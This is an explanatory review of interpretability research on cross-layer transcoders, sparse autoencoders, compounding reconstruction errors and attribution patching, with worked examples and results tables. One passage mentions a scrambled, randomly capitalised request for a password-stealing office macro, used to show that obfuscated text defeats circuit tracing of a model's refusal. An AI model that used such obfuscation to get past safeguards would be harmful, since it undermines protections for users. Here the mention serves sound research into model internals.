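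The researchers trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs, and PLTs for comparison. Both types reconstructed the MLP outputs perfectly. The layer 1 PLT read only e, f, g and h, and its features were active only when the whole expression was true, so it kept the second step of the computation.

With enough features and a strong enough sparsity penalty, the CLT had no active features in layer 1. Eight features in layer 0 produced all of its output. Four of them each detected one of the four inputs that make the expression true, and wrote both the intermediate values and the final result. The other four detected that one of the XORs was false and cancelled the corresponding values.

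A single layer can do this because it can store the answers as a lookup table. For example, the sum a − b + c − d is 4 for the input (1, −1, 1, −1) and at most 2 for the other 15 inputs, so a feature with a threshold of 3 recognises that input in one step. The original network contains no such table, and removing its layer-1 neuron or cutting the path from layer 0 to layer 1 eliminates the final result. The CLT reconstructed every layer exactly, but it makes both layers appear to work in parallel, directly from the inputs. Requiring it to reconstruct every layer therefore does not prevent skipped steps.

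One reader of the study asked for inputs on which the CLT and the network disagree, because an unfaithful circuit matters most when it makes wrong predictions. Such an input is easy to find for a four-feature table like the one above. If a is 2.5 and the other inputs are 0, the network computes e = 1.5 and i = 0.5. None of the four sums exceeds 2.5, so no feature reaches the threshold and the table gives 0.

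Georg Lange agreed that such tests would be useful but considered faithfulness a stronger requirement than correct predictions on new inputs. For example, two models could multiply any two numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. Another reader pointed out that one layer can compute this Boolean function and asked whether the missing step matters. Lange replied that a CLT's purpose is to show how the original model solved the task.

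### Why the loss favours shortcuts

A shallow version of a deep computation often needs many more features. The network could check $n$ pairs instead of two with $2n+1$ neurons, while a lookup table would need $2^n$ entries, one for each combination that makes the expression true. Two pairs require 4 entries, and 20 pairs require about a million. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that their toy model has only 16 possible inputs. For larger problems, a table may not fit into the dictionary.

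But only a few entries of a table are active at once, and the sparsity penalty applies to active features, so a large table adds little to the penalty as long as the dictionary has room for it. The table also only needs to cover inputs that are common in the training data.

The CLT penalty also increases little when a feature writes to more layers. It joins all of a feature's decoder vectors into one, so the penalty for writing equally to $N$ layers grows only as $\sqrt{N}$. If each vector has length 1, the penalty for writing to 16 layers is 4, whereas penalizing each vector separately would give 16. The sixteenth layer adds only $\sqrt{16}-\sqrt{15} \approx 0.13$, while a new feature that writes to that layer alone would add 1. Once an early feature is active, using it to predict later MLPs therefore adds less penalty than activating more features there. A TopK CLT doesn't penalize length,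 so an active feature can write to more layers without any penalty.

Attention limits a CLT's ability to skip steps. A CLT feature predicts MLP outputs only at its own token, using only what the residual stream contains at its layer. If attention in layer 20 brings in information from another token, a layer-1 feature has no direct access to it. Shortcuts should therefore be easiest when all the steps take place at one token, as they do in the Boolean network. CLTs do find some intermediate steps in language models. For example, a CLT found the Texas features that Claude 3.5 Haiku used to get from Dallas to Austin, and interventions confirmed their role.

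### Evidence from GPT-2 and Gemma

The true circuits of language models are unknown, so Lange and colleagues tested two predictions of their argument. If early features do the computation of later ones, a CLT should have more active features in its early layers than PLTs do. They trained both on GPT-2 small with 10,000 features per layer, with about 12 to 15 active on average. In the CLT, layer 0 often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, and the last layers had especially few. The PLTs had similar numbers of active features at every layer, although the researchers trained them jointly to make the comparison fair.

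CLT graphs should also attribute the output mostly to early layers. To check this, the researchers ran 60 prompts through Gemma 2 2B, including memorised texts, prompts they had written themselves and random sentences from the internet. They then calculated what share of the positive contributions to the top logit came from features in layers 0 to $n$:

$$C(n) = \frac{\sum_{\ell \le n}\sum_{k \in E_\ell} w_k}{\sum_{\ell}\sum_{k \in E_\ell} w_k},$$

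where $E_\ell$ contains the positive edges from features in layer $\ell$, and $w_k$ is the weight of edge $k$. With PLTs, the share grew roughly in proportion to depth. With the CLT, nearly all of it came from layers 0 and 1.

Both results fit the theory, but a CLT that skipped no steps would also lean towards early layers, because it merges each amplification chain into one feature at the chain's first layer. That feature's edges include everything it writes to later layers. Neither measurement distinguishes this harmless merging from skipped steps. The Gemma comparison also used a CLT and PLTs from different groups, so some of the gap may come from differences in training.

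Other CLTs spread their features differently. According to the joint report introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, the number of active features generally rises through the model, then drops sharply in the last few layers. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a CLT for the 36-layer Qwen3-8B that activates exactly 360 features per token and can distribute them freely over the layers. It activated the most features in the middle layers, with a peak of 14.4 in layer 16, and only 0.9 in the last layer. A CLT trained with JumpReLU also peaked in layer 16, but its counts varied much more, from 1.35 to 28.49.

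Between layers 5 and 27, the CLT mostly gave more features to the layers that were harder to reconstruct, with a correlation of 0.85. The first layers were an exception. Layer 3 received 13.8 features although it was easy to reconstruct, which Zhuo and colleagues link to the low penalty for writing to later layers. Several late layers received few features although they were still fairly hard to reconstruct, because earlier features predicted part of their output. Early features therefore help reconstruct later layers in this model too, but they are far less dominant than in GPT-2 small. The extreme skew in GPT-2 small thus seems to come from the model or the training set-up rather than from a property all CLTs share.

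### Two accounts of the MIT licence

The most concrete example from a language model is a prediction in the text of the MIT licence, a standard software licence that appears word for word in many places. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell". Lange and colleagues traced this prediction with both kinds of transcoder.

In the PLT graph, two groups of late features together raised the probability of "sell" to almost 100%. One group promoted forms of "sell", such as "sold" and "selling". The other responded to lists of present-tense verbs and promoted more of them, such as "edit", "build" and "install". The verb features received input from the verbs in the list, and the "sell" features received input from a larger circuit that recognised "and/or" and the software licence. On this account, the model mostly uses its general knowledge of language, and a few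 memorised associations correct the result.

The CLT graph also had a feature for "sell" words and one that responded to the commas in this particular list. Both were connected mainly to features in layers 0 and 1, which identified single tokens or were active on almost any text. The researchers found no counterpart to the verb features. According to this graph, the model just looks up the next word of a memorised text.

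Lange and colleagues then checked whether the verb features also played a role outside the MIT licence. The features were active at the expected places in 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs, and in none of 20 control prompts. Steering two of them at −0.7 times their strength changed the model's prediction from "sell" to "selling". In an invented licence with a similar list, the same intervention made words such as "publishing" and "licensing" more likely. They argue that a CLT could not reasonably merge the verb features into a feature for the MIT licence, because the verb features were not specific to that licence.

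The steering results show that Gemma responds to these directions even in a text it can't have memorised. They are weaker evidence about how it completes the real licence. The two features are in layers 22 and 25 of a 26-layer model, so they act close to the output. Pushing the model away from present-tense verbs there could change "sell" to "selling" even if the model had retrieved "sell" from memory.

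Lange and colleagues accept that the CLT may be right in this case and that the intermediate features may be artifacts of the PLTs. A reader objected that this particular CLT might have missed a feature. Lange replied that the theory predicts missing features in the middle layers, and that the group was working on more case studies. Lange also mentioned an unexplained finding that CLTs fail on memorised sequences, which should be the easiest texts for a lookup table. Both points make it hard to generalise from a memorised licence.

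### Single-layer transcoders can be wrong too

PLTs are not a reliable standard for judging CLTs. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note from Anthropic, shows how a transcoder for a single layer can memorise an input that the original network treats like any other. The network computes the absolute value of each number in a list, using two neurons per number:

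$$y_j = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_j) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_j).$$

In the training data, most inputs are random lists in which each number is either 0 or between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on these alone learns almost exactly the network's own features. Olah then made one particular list, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$, appear repeatedly. When it made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned an extra feature of the form

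$$y \mathrel{+}= p \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\, p\cdot x - b),$$

which recognises $p$ and writes $p$. The features for the first three numbers shifted so that they no longer responded to $p$. This saves activations, because the network's own method needs three active features on $p$ and the memorised version needs one. Whether such a feature formed depended on the product of two quantities: how often $p$ appeared and how strong the sparsity penalty was.

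The memorised feature gives the right answer for $p$ but not when $p$ changes slightly. With $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, lowering the first number from 1 to 0.8 reduces the feature's strength to 0.8. If no other feature reacts, the transcoder's first three outputs are (0.8, 0.8, 0.8), while the network's are (0.8, 1, 1).

The MIT licence is also a frequently repeated text, so a transcoder could have learned features for it even if the model treats it much like other text. The graph would then look more like memorisation than it should. This could have happened with the CLT for Gemma even if it skipped no steps.

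This kind of error has limited scope in an ordinary transcoder. Olah points out that each transcoder must predict the true activations after a single nonlinear step, which leaves little room for a different mechanism. CLTs loosen this limit because a feature can predict the outputs of many successive MLPs in a single step.

### Possible remedies

Olah's proposed solution is to compare how the outputs of the transcoder and the MLP respond to small changes in the input. The *Jacobian* $J$ is the matrix of these responses, and the additional loss term is

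$$\| J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{transcoder}} \|_F^2,$$

the sum of the squared differences between the entries. Calculating both matrices in full would be very expensive, but one can estimate the difference cheaply by multiplying each matrix by random vectors. In the absolute-value example, this removed the memorised feature, although some of the other features remained slightly off.

A transcoder could match the Jacobian spuriously by learning barely active features with large weights, since these change the Jacobian with little loss of sparsity. A perfect match may also be undesirable. If a feature is spread over ten neurons that also help represent other things, the Jacobian contains one large component for the feature and nine small ones for everything else. Matching the small components would mean modelling side effects of superposition.

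Jacobian matching should also detect the skipped step in the Boolean network. When both XORs are true, raising e raises i in the network, but the CLT's prediction of i doesn't depend on e. However, Jacobian matching would also penalize a CLT for merging the Copenhagen features, because there too the later MLPs depend on the earlier ones' outputs. Lange and colleagues suspect that faithfulness conflicts more generally with the merging that makes CLTs useful.

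They thought the most promising remedy was to add up the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors, as the original crosscoder loss does, instead of joining the vectors and taking the length of the result. They had not tested this, but Jakob Hansen tried it while training CLTs for Qwen3 models and reported that it made little difference to how the number of active features varied from layer to layer. It also widened the range of decoder lengths, which made the penalty's scale harder to set.

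The tanh in the CLT penalty may explain this result. Hansen's description suggests that the sum was inside the tanh, which levels off at 1. With a scale of 1, the penalty for an active feature that writes to 16 layers is $\tanh(4) \approx 0.999$ in the joined version and $\tanh(16) \approx 1.000$ in the summed one. The penalty for sixteen separate features would be $16\tanh(1) \approx 12.2$. The change therefore barely increases the penalty on the shortcut, unless the scale is small enough to keep the tanh nearly linear. Applying the tanh to each layer's vector separately and summing the results would penalize the single feature and the sixteen separate features equally, but it would also remove the reward for merging repeated features.

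Another proposal is to penalise large differences between layers in the number of active features, though this could force a CLT to invent features for layers that do very little. Zhuo and colleagues tested a similar constraint for a different purpose, requiring exactly ten active features in every layer. The resulting CLT left 27.6% of the variance in MLP outputs unexplained, compared with 27.1% for the CLT that could distribute its features freely, and its average replacement score was 0.577 instead of 0.617. The even distribution thus reduced performance only modestly, but the experiment didn't measure whether it preserved more intermediate steps. Early features could still predict later outputs under this constraint.

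Lange and colleagues also suggest limiting each feature to about the next five layers, which would reduce the compute needed for training. A feature could then no longer jump over most of the network, but it could still skip steps within its window. In the Boolean network, the skipped step is in the next layer, so only a PLT would rule out the skip. Another idea is to reward features whose activity correlates with that of the actual neurons at each layer.

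Researchers who use existing CLTs have to look for skipped steps themselves. One strong warning sign is a layer with clearly active neurons but no active CLT features. Another is an MLP whose ablation changes the answer even though the graph shows nothing important there. Researchers can then cut the path between two layers to test whether the later one depends on the earlier one's result. These checks work best when a researcher already suspects a particular step. Barez and colleagues still list how to reliably detect unfaithful CLT explanations as an open question.

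## How reconstruction errors accumulate over layers

Even a transcoder that preserves every intermediate step gets part of its MLP's output wrong. A replacement model uses transcoders at every layer, so the errors of earlier transcoders affect the inputs to later ones. Ameisen and colleagues warn that such errors can compound. Their 18-layer replacement model matched the original model's top token on only half of the test prompts.

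If the transcoder in layer 10 leaves out part of its MLP's output, the residual stream differs slightly from what the original model would produce on that text. The transcoder in layer 11 was trained only on residual streams from the original model, so it may reconstruct its own MLP's output less accurately when given the altered one.

Thresholds can amplify reconstruction errors. Suppose a JumpReLU feature activates only when its input exceeds 1.0, and on some text its input should be 1.03. If errors from earlier layers lower the input to 0.98, the feature's activation drops from 1.03 to zero, so an input error of 0.05 becomes an activation error of 1.03. The original MLP would probably have changed much less, because its neurons respond gradually.

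### A simple model of error growth

Suppose every transcoder adds an error whose length is a share $e$ of the residual stream's length, and every later layer multiplies the share of the existing errors by $g$. How the total grows over $L$ layers depends on the directions of the errors and on $g$. Independent errors are nearly at right angles in a space with thousands of dimensions, so their squared lengths add up. Errors that all point the same way add up directly. This gives

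$$E_{\text{independent}} = e\sqrt{L}, \qquad E_{\text{aligned}} = eL, \qquad E_{\text{amplified}} = e\sqrt{\frac{g^{2L}-1}{g^2-1}}.$$

The first two formulas assume $g = 1$. The third covers independent errors that grow or shrink from layer to layer. With $e = 1\%$, the total errors are as follows.

| Errors | 18 layers | 126 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, fading by 5% per layer | 2.9% | 3.2% |
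| Independent | 4.2% | 11.2% |
| Aligned | 18% | 126% |
| Independent, growing by 5% per layer | 6.8% | 1,460% |

An error 15 times as long as the stream means only that the replacement model would have failed long before layer 126. The per-layer error of 1% is also optimistic. A transcoder that explains 90% of the variance in an MLP's output leaves an error about a third as long as that output ($\sqrt{0.1} \approx 0.32$). If the output is a tenth as long as the stream, the error is about 3% of the stream's length, and every entry in the table triples.

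The value of $g$ could be above or below 1. Layers that amplify features also amplify errors that resemble those features, and transcoders that activate incorrectly on altered inputs add new errors in response to old ones. But an old error loses influence if the residual stream keeps growing, and neighbouring layers in many models partly undo each other's changes.

Tests on shallow models can't show whether growth or fading of errors dominates in deep ones. The total for growing errors is only 2.3 times the total for fading errors after 18 layers, but more than 400 times after 126 layers.

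### Replacing more and more of an image model

Chatzoudis and colleagues measured how classification accuracy changes as CLTs replace the MLPs in more layers. They trained the CLTs on activations from unaltered 12-layer image models, then fed each CLT's output into the layers above. The table gives one model's accuracy on two sets of images, with MLPs replaced for all tokens.

| MLPs replaced | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
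|---|---|---|
| None | 61.7% | 80.4% |
| Last 2 | 61.2% | 80.6% |
| Last 5 | 62.1% | 80.4% |
| Last 9 | 54.8% | 75.4% |
| All 12 | 51.1% | 68.9% |

Replacing up to five layers did almost no harm, but replacing all 12 lowered performance by about 11 percentage points. Each larger set of replaced layers starts earlier in the network, so the drop could come from the number of layers replaced or from the early layers themselves. Late layers are also easier to replace without harm, because the model's answer is computed from the token that summarises the image, and an error in the last MLP's output for an image patch can no longer reach that token.

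On CIFAR-100, replacing the early layers with CLT reconstructions lowered accuracy more than their own reconstruction errors would suggest. The CLT explained at least 96% of the variance in the first MLP's output. It did worst in the third quarter of the network, at about 86%. Replacing the last five layers, which include most of that quarter, did not lower accuracy. But when the last nine layers were already replaced, replacing the first three as well lowered accuracy by another 3.7 points. Small early errors pass through more layers, so they have more opportunity to grow.

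The accuracy of each layer's reconstruction also matters. A second model, which divides images into smaller patches, was easier to reconstruct. On ImageNet-100, the CLT left 5.5% of the variance unexplained, compared with 10% for the first model. Replacing all the second model's MLPs lowered classification accuracy by 3.4 points, compared with 11.5 for the first.

Cross-layer features did not prevent errors from accumulating. When all layers were replaced, per-layer transcoders did slightly better than cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), scoring 70.1% on ImageNet-100 and 53.9% on CIFAR-100. This may be because a CLT feature that wrongly stays off is missing from every later output it should have written to. The errors at those layers then share a cause and may point in similar directions, which would bring them closer to the aligned case.

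### A diffusion model with 32 transcoders

*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) tested full replacement in FLUX.1 [schnell], which generates images from text. The model starts from noise and runs the whole network four times, improving the image each time. Its first 19 blocks have separate MLPs for the image and the text. Mazur and colleagues trained transcoders for both MLPs in 16 of these blocks and replaced all 32 MLPs at once, without correcting any errors.

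Across 512 prompts, the vectors that the model's decoder turns into pixels had an average cosine similarity of 0.78 between the replacement model and the original. The images kept their overall composition, and most differences were in textures, small objects and sharp edges. This is a fairly good result for four passes through the transcoders, but the other 41 of the model's 57 blocks ran unchanged.

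A second experiment shows amplification more directly. In a local replacement model, error terms make every output exact except for the computer's rounding. Mazur and colleagues used such a model for one of the four passes and ran the original model for the rest. The mean squared error in the final vector was 0.00008 when they replaced the last pass, 0.0005 for the third, 0.003 for the second and 0.025 for the first.

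If rounding causes errors of similar size in every pass, each further pass through the original model multiplied the squared error by roughly 6 to 8, so the error's length grew about 2.6 times per pass. That growth would be exponential, and it would come from the original model rather than from poor transcoders. Rounding errors also grew from block to block within a single pass, but they remained small.

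### Why 98.7% agreement and 50% agreement can't be compared

Much deeper replacement models seem to do far better than the 18-layer one. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied how Qwen3 models store and retrieve facts about a user. They used the per-layer transcoders from *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. The replacement model's top token matched the original's on 98.7% of prompts for the models with 28 and 40 layers, and on 97.3% for the two models with 36 layers.

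These figures don't show that errors stopped accumulating. Mao and colleagues compared one token on each of 150 prompts per model, at a point where a fixed template restricts what can come next. In a third of the prompts, the model had to choose one of four commands for updating its memory. By contrast, Ameisen and colleagues kept only prompts on which the original model was less than 80% confident.

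The more confident the original model is, the larger an error has to be to change its top token. If the model gives its top token 95% probability and the runner-up 3%, their logits differ by $\ln(0.95/0.03) \approx 3.5$. If the probabilities are 40% and 35%, the difference is only 0.13. An error that raises the runner-up's logit by 0.5 relative to the top token's would therefore change the top token only in the 40% case. As a result, the same replacement model can match the original's top token on close to 100% of one set of prompts and 50% of another.

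Mao and colleagues also don't say whether this test included the error terms they use for tracing. If it did, the replacement model would match the original no matter how inaccurate the transcoders were. The differences between the Qwen3 models are tiny, since 98.7% is 148 of 150 prompts and 97.3% is 146.

The per-token match rate also overstates how often whole answers match. If a replacement model had an independent 98.7% chance of matching the original model on each token, it would reproduce a 50-token answer in full only 52% of the time. A fair comparison between replacement models would use the same kind of text and a measure sensitive to small changes, such as the increase in prediction loss.

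### What the errors contain

The simple model above treats errors as random vectors, but real errors affect a transformer's predictions more. In *SAE Reconstruction Errors Are (Empirically) Pathological*, Wes Gurnee (2024) replaced activations in GPT-2 small with either SAE reconstructions or random vectors at the same distance from the original. The reconstructions changed its predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random vectors did. The length of an error is therefore a poor guide to its effect, and errors seem to lie in directions that later layers are sensitive to.

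The errors may contain features the dictionary has not learned. Suppose an SAE has no feature for the Baltic region, but the model represents the region as a fixed direction. The missing part of the activation is then roughly its component along that direction, which a linear map can compute from the activation. A linear map usually cannot predict errors that the SAE itself causes, for example when a threshold turns a feature off.

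Engels, Riggs and Tegmark (2024) found in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that a linear map could predict about half of an SAE's error vector from the activation. The other half appeared to contain fewer unlearned features, so at least some of it probably comes from the SAE itself. Larger and smaller SAEs also had high error on mostly the same pieces of text. Adding features should therefore remove some of the error but may leave much of it.

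Errors can also carry information the model needs for a particular answer, as in the earlier example of subject–verb agreement in Gemma 2 2B. Replacing the errors with those from a sentence with a different subject made the verb form for that subject more likely. Damage from the SAE alone would not easily explain this result.

Mazur and colleagues found that in the diffusion model's pruned graphs, features carried 46% of the input to a typical image feature and error nodes carried 30%. The error nodes' share also includes contributions from features that the search left out to stay within its budget. Features carried 84% of the input to a typical text feature, as text features were easier to reconstruct.

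### When error nodes block a trace

Adding error terms back prevents errors from growing as the model runs, but leaves gaps in the attribution graph where a trace has to stop. These gaps affect long chains most. If errors supply 20% of the input at every step, only about 11% of the influence can be traced back through ten steps.

In some cases almost the whole graph consists of error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for an office macro to find and steal passwords, with many of the letters scrambled and capitalised at random. The model refused. Features related to refusal were active where its answer began, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace how the model had recognised the request as harmful.

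The CLT's training data probably included little text like this. Its features could not represent the scrambled words, although the model itself evidently processed them well enough to refuse. This is a serious limitation for safety work, because attempts to get around a model's safeguards often use unusual text.

### Encoding only what is new at each layer

One way to limit accumulation is to make each dictionary less sensitive to earlier errors. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, start from the fact that a linear map plus a constant can predict much of a later layer's residual stream from an earlier one. They select a few layers and fit such a map between each pair of neighbours in the selection:

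$$h_{m+1} \approx A_m h_m + c_m.$$

They then train the SAE for layer $m+1$ only on the part that the map fails to predict,

$$r_{m+1} = h_{m+1} - (A_m h_m + c_m).$$

The method, called a *residualized SAE* (ReSAE), reconstructs a layer by applying the map to the previous layer's reconstruction and adding the SAE's output.

Suppose that replacing layer $m$ introduces an error $\delta$. The stream at the next selected layer becomes $h_{m+1} + A_m\delta + d$, where $d$ is the part of the change that the map doesn't predict. An ordinary SAE has to encode this altered vector. A ReSAE first subtracts the map's prediction, $A_m(h_m + \delta) + c_m$, which is computed from the reconstructed layer $m$. The two terms with $\delta$ cancel, and the SAE receives $r_{m+1} + d$. If the network carries the error forward roughly as the map predicts, $d$ is small and this input is much closer to the SAE's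 training data.

However, the earlier error remains in the stream, because the method keeps $A_m\delta$ out of the SAE's input and then adds it back. If an early dictionary misses some information, the maps can't recover it later.

Poduval and colleagues tested ReSAEs on Gemma 2 9B by replacing the residual stream with its reconstruction at four to seven of the model's 42 layers. The prediction loss rose by 1.59 to 2.37 with ordinary SAEs and by 0.74 to 1.09 with ReSAEs, about half as much. The increase with ReSAEs is still large for so few layers, since it makes the model's perplexity two to three times as high.

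The same ReSAEs raised the loss by only 0.03 to 0.06 when every layer's reconstruction came from the original model's activations. At least 90% of the loss increase in the ordinary test therefore depended on inputs altered by earlier reconstructions. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of compounding, because a residual-stream SAE overwrites the whole stream, so with clean inputs the reconstruction at the last selected layer erases any changes that earlier replacements caused.

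The gains depended on how many features were active at each layer. In the smaller Pythia-1.4B, with four layers replaced, ordinary SAEs gave a lower loss when only a few features were active, while ReSAEs gave a lower loss with 160 or 320. For ordinary SAEs, replacing the four layers together did much less damage than the sum of the damage from replacing each one alone, so single-layer tests predicted the combined result poorly. The two figures were much closer for ReSAEs with at least 80 active features, which made the combined result easier to predict.

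ReSAEs reconstructed activations less accurately than ordinary SAEs, explaining 78% to 86% of the variance in Pythia compared with 82% to 90%. They could still preserve predictions better, which fits Gurnee's finding that the size of an error does not determine its effect. Their features were also less redundant and usually better at identifying topics and other labels in text. But they mostly did worse in a test that removes a misleading cue, such as a person's gender, while keeping the information needed for the task.

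The maps also make tracing less direct. A feature that persists from one selected layer to the next now passes through a large matrix instead of appearing in the later dictionary. The matrix may hide real steps as well. If the model usually computes one feature from another, a linear map may learn to predict the second from the first, making the later SAE less likely to represent the second. CLTs can skip steps for a similar reason.

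### Training against the model's final output

Another remedy is to train dictionaries on what matters for the model's predictions. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, inserted an SAE into a model and trained it to keep the output probabilities close to the original ones. If $p$ is the original distribution over next tokens and $\hat p$ the distribution with the SAE inserted, the main part of the loss is

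$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\hat p) = \sum_t p(t)\,\log\frac{p(t)}{\hat p(t)}.$$

When SAEs are trained to preserve the model's predictions, errors that don't affect the prediction add nothing to the training loss, but small errors in sensitive directions can add a lot. These SAEs preserved more of the model's performance than ordinary SAEs did, with fewer active features. Each training step takes more computation because it has to run the rest of the model and send gradients back through it.

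Training a whole replacement model this way also exposes every transcoder to the altered inputs it will receive in use. Later transcoders can then learn to compensate for earlier errors, but they may do so with features that have no counterpart in the original model. For example, a feature in layer 40 might only subtract a typical error from layer 10. This would improve the predictions but add a computation to the graph that the original model doesn't perform.

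Braun and colleagues saw a related problem with single SAEs, where the output could be right even though activations in later layers differed from the original ones. They therefore tested a version that also penalises these differences. It preserved predictions about as well and followed the original model's computation more closely.

In the joint report on circuit tracing, fine-tuning all of GPT-2's transcoders together improved the predictions but slightly lowered the replacement score. The remaining errors did less harm to the output but accounted for a slightly larger share of the influence in the graphs.

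## Whether a traced chain predicts the effect of a change

A local replacement model includes error terms that make it reproduce the original model's output on the prompt it was built for, even if the chains in its graph are wrong. Researchers can test a chain by changing one link and checking whether the later links and the output change as the graph predicts.

*Activation patching* is the most direct way to measure the effect of a change. It overwrites one component's activation, usually with the value from a different text, and runs the rest of the model again. Each component needs its own run on each prompt, so testing all 5,120 attention heads in Llama 3.1 70B on 100 prompts takes about half a million runs. Most tracing methods therefore estimate effects from gradients, which cover every component at once.

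### How gradients pass credit back

Let $M$ be a score, such as the gap between two logits, and suppose a component's activation changes from $a$ to $a + \delta$. The true effect is $\Delta$, and *attribution patching* estimates it as $\hat\Delta$:

$$\Delta = M(a+\delta) - M(a), \qquad \hat\Delta = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta.$$

Backpropagation computes the gradient from the last layer to the first. If $g_\ell$ is the gradient of the score with respect to the residual stream after layer $\ell$, and $J_\ell$ describes how layer $\ell$'s update responds to small changes in its input, then

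$$g_\ell = (I+J_{\ell+1})^\top (I+J_{\ell+2})^\top \cdots (I+J_L)^\top g_L.$$

Multiplying out the brackets gives one term for every path from layer $\ell$ to the output, so a single backward pass sums the credit along all paths without listing them. But each $J_\ell$ is accurate only for tiny changes, and replacing one name with another is not tiny. The edges of an attribution graph are derivatives of the same kind, taken with attention patterns and normalisation frozen.

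### Three estimates for one saturating function

Suppose a later neuron computes $f(x) = \min(x, 1)$ and the score equals its output. At $x = 3$ the function is flat, so the gradient is zero, even though reducing $x$ to 0 would lower the score by 1.

*Integrated gradients* avoids this problem by averaging the gradient along the straight line from the old value to the new one. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) uses less compute. It replaces the gradient with coefficients from relevance propagation, an older method for explaining predictions. For an activation function, its rule keeps the ratio of output to input fixed at its original value, which is $1/3$ at $x = 3$.

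| Change in $x$ | True effect | Gradient | Integrated gradients | RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 to 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.83 |
| 3 to 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.33 |
| 0.5 to 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

Integrated gradients is exact here because the slopes along the whole line add up to the total change. With only ten evenly spaced points, it gives −0.9 in the first row. RelP is exact when the new value is 0 but can be wrong otherwise. In the last row, both methods that need little compute overestimate the effect fivefold because they extrapolate from the initial slope.

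Attention saturates in a similar way, since an attention weight close to 1 hardly responds to small changes. *AtP* (2024) identifies this as one of two reasons why attribution patching misses important components. The other is that a component's effects along different paths can cancel. If a component raises the score by 5 along one path and lowers it by 4.5 along another, the true effect is 0.5, and a 10% error in the first path alone can hide it. The paper recomputes the attention weights exactly to address saturation, and drops random parts of the backward pass so that the two effects do not always cancel.

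### How accurate the estimates are in deep models

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching and RelP with activation patching on 100 prompts from the name task. The table gives the correlations with activation patching.

| Model | Layers | MLP outputs, gradient | MLP outputs, RelP | Residual stream, gradient | Residual stream, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 0.195 | 0.992 | 0.753 | 0.968 |
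| GPT-2 medium | 24 | 0.551 | 0.993 | 0.671 | 0.884 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 26 | 0.910 | 0.952 | 0.391 | 0.769 |
| Qwen2 7B | 28 | 0.471 | 0.622 | 0.230 | 0.549 |
| GPT-2 large | 36 | 0.006 | 0.956 | 0.740 | 0.853 |

The number of layers alone doesn't predict accuracy. Gradients were almost useless for the MLPs of GPT-2 large but worked well for those of Gemma 2 2B. RelP was better than gradients in every row, although its correlations were only moderate in Qwen2 7B, the largest model. Estimates can correlate highly with the actual effects and still all be too large by the same factor. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that gradients overestimated the effects of connections about twofold on average.

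The direction of the error varies too. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) tested two models that control robots. In one, the gradient estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with activation patching results. In the other, the estimates increasingly underestimated effects in later layers, and for one type of change they had the wrong sign.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error to the way the rest of the network responds to a change. The curvature of this response was 2 to 66 times as large as that of the component's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. A correction therefore has to take the later layers into account. If $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the score, the corrected estimate is

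$$\hat\Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta,$$

which takes one additional backward pass per component. For larger changes, the method splits $\delta$ into several steps and applies the correction at each. On the saturating function at $x = 3$, a single correction would not help, because the second derivative is zero there as well. Several steps would reach the part where the function slopes.

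The table shows the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Gradient | One correction | Five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | – |
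| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | – |

Zhang and Wang did not run integrated gradients on Llama because treating each head separately would have taken about 25 GPU-days per task. Their correction worked well on names but barely helped with facts. In Pythia-410M, a single step overshot badly. Even in GPT-2 small, one head that detects repeated names had the seventh-largest true effect, but gradients ranked it 27th.

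Another option is to measure a few effects exactly and use them to correct the estimates of the rest. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that many components' errors on a given prompt have the same sign. They measured a small sample of MLP neurons exactly and shifted the other estimates by the sample's median error. In Qwen3-32B, this reduced the average error by 14% to 18% compared with spending the same time on exact measurements of the neurons with the largest estimates. Corrections learned on earlier prompts were less reliable. They reduced the error in average effects by 75% to 79% on a factual task, but increased it by 52% on the name task in Qwen2.5 7B.

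### Broken chains and cancelling paths

Long chains add two errors of their own. The first is what Ameisen and colleagues call "chain-breaking": one missing feature ends the trace. If the dictionary captures each link with probability $p$, independently of the others, a chain of $n$ links survives intact with probability $p^n$. For $p = 0.95$ and $n = 20$ this is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36.$$

If a dictionary captures each link with 95% probability, independently of the others, the chance that it captures every link in a 100-link chain is 0.6%. To keep 90% of 20-link chains intact, it would have to capture 99.5% of links. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) that merges a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features into one raises the chance of capturing the whole chain from 70% to 95%.

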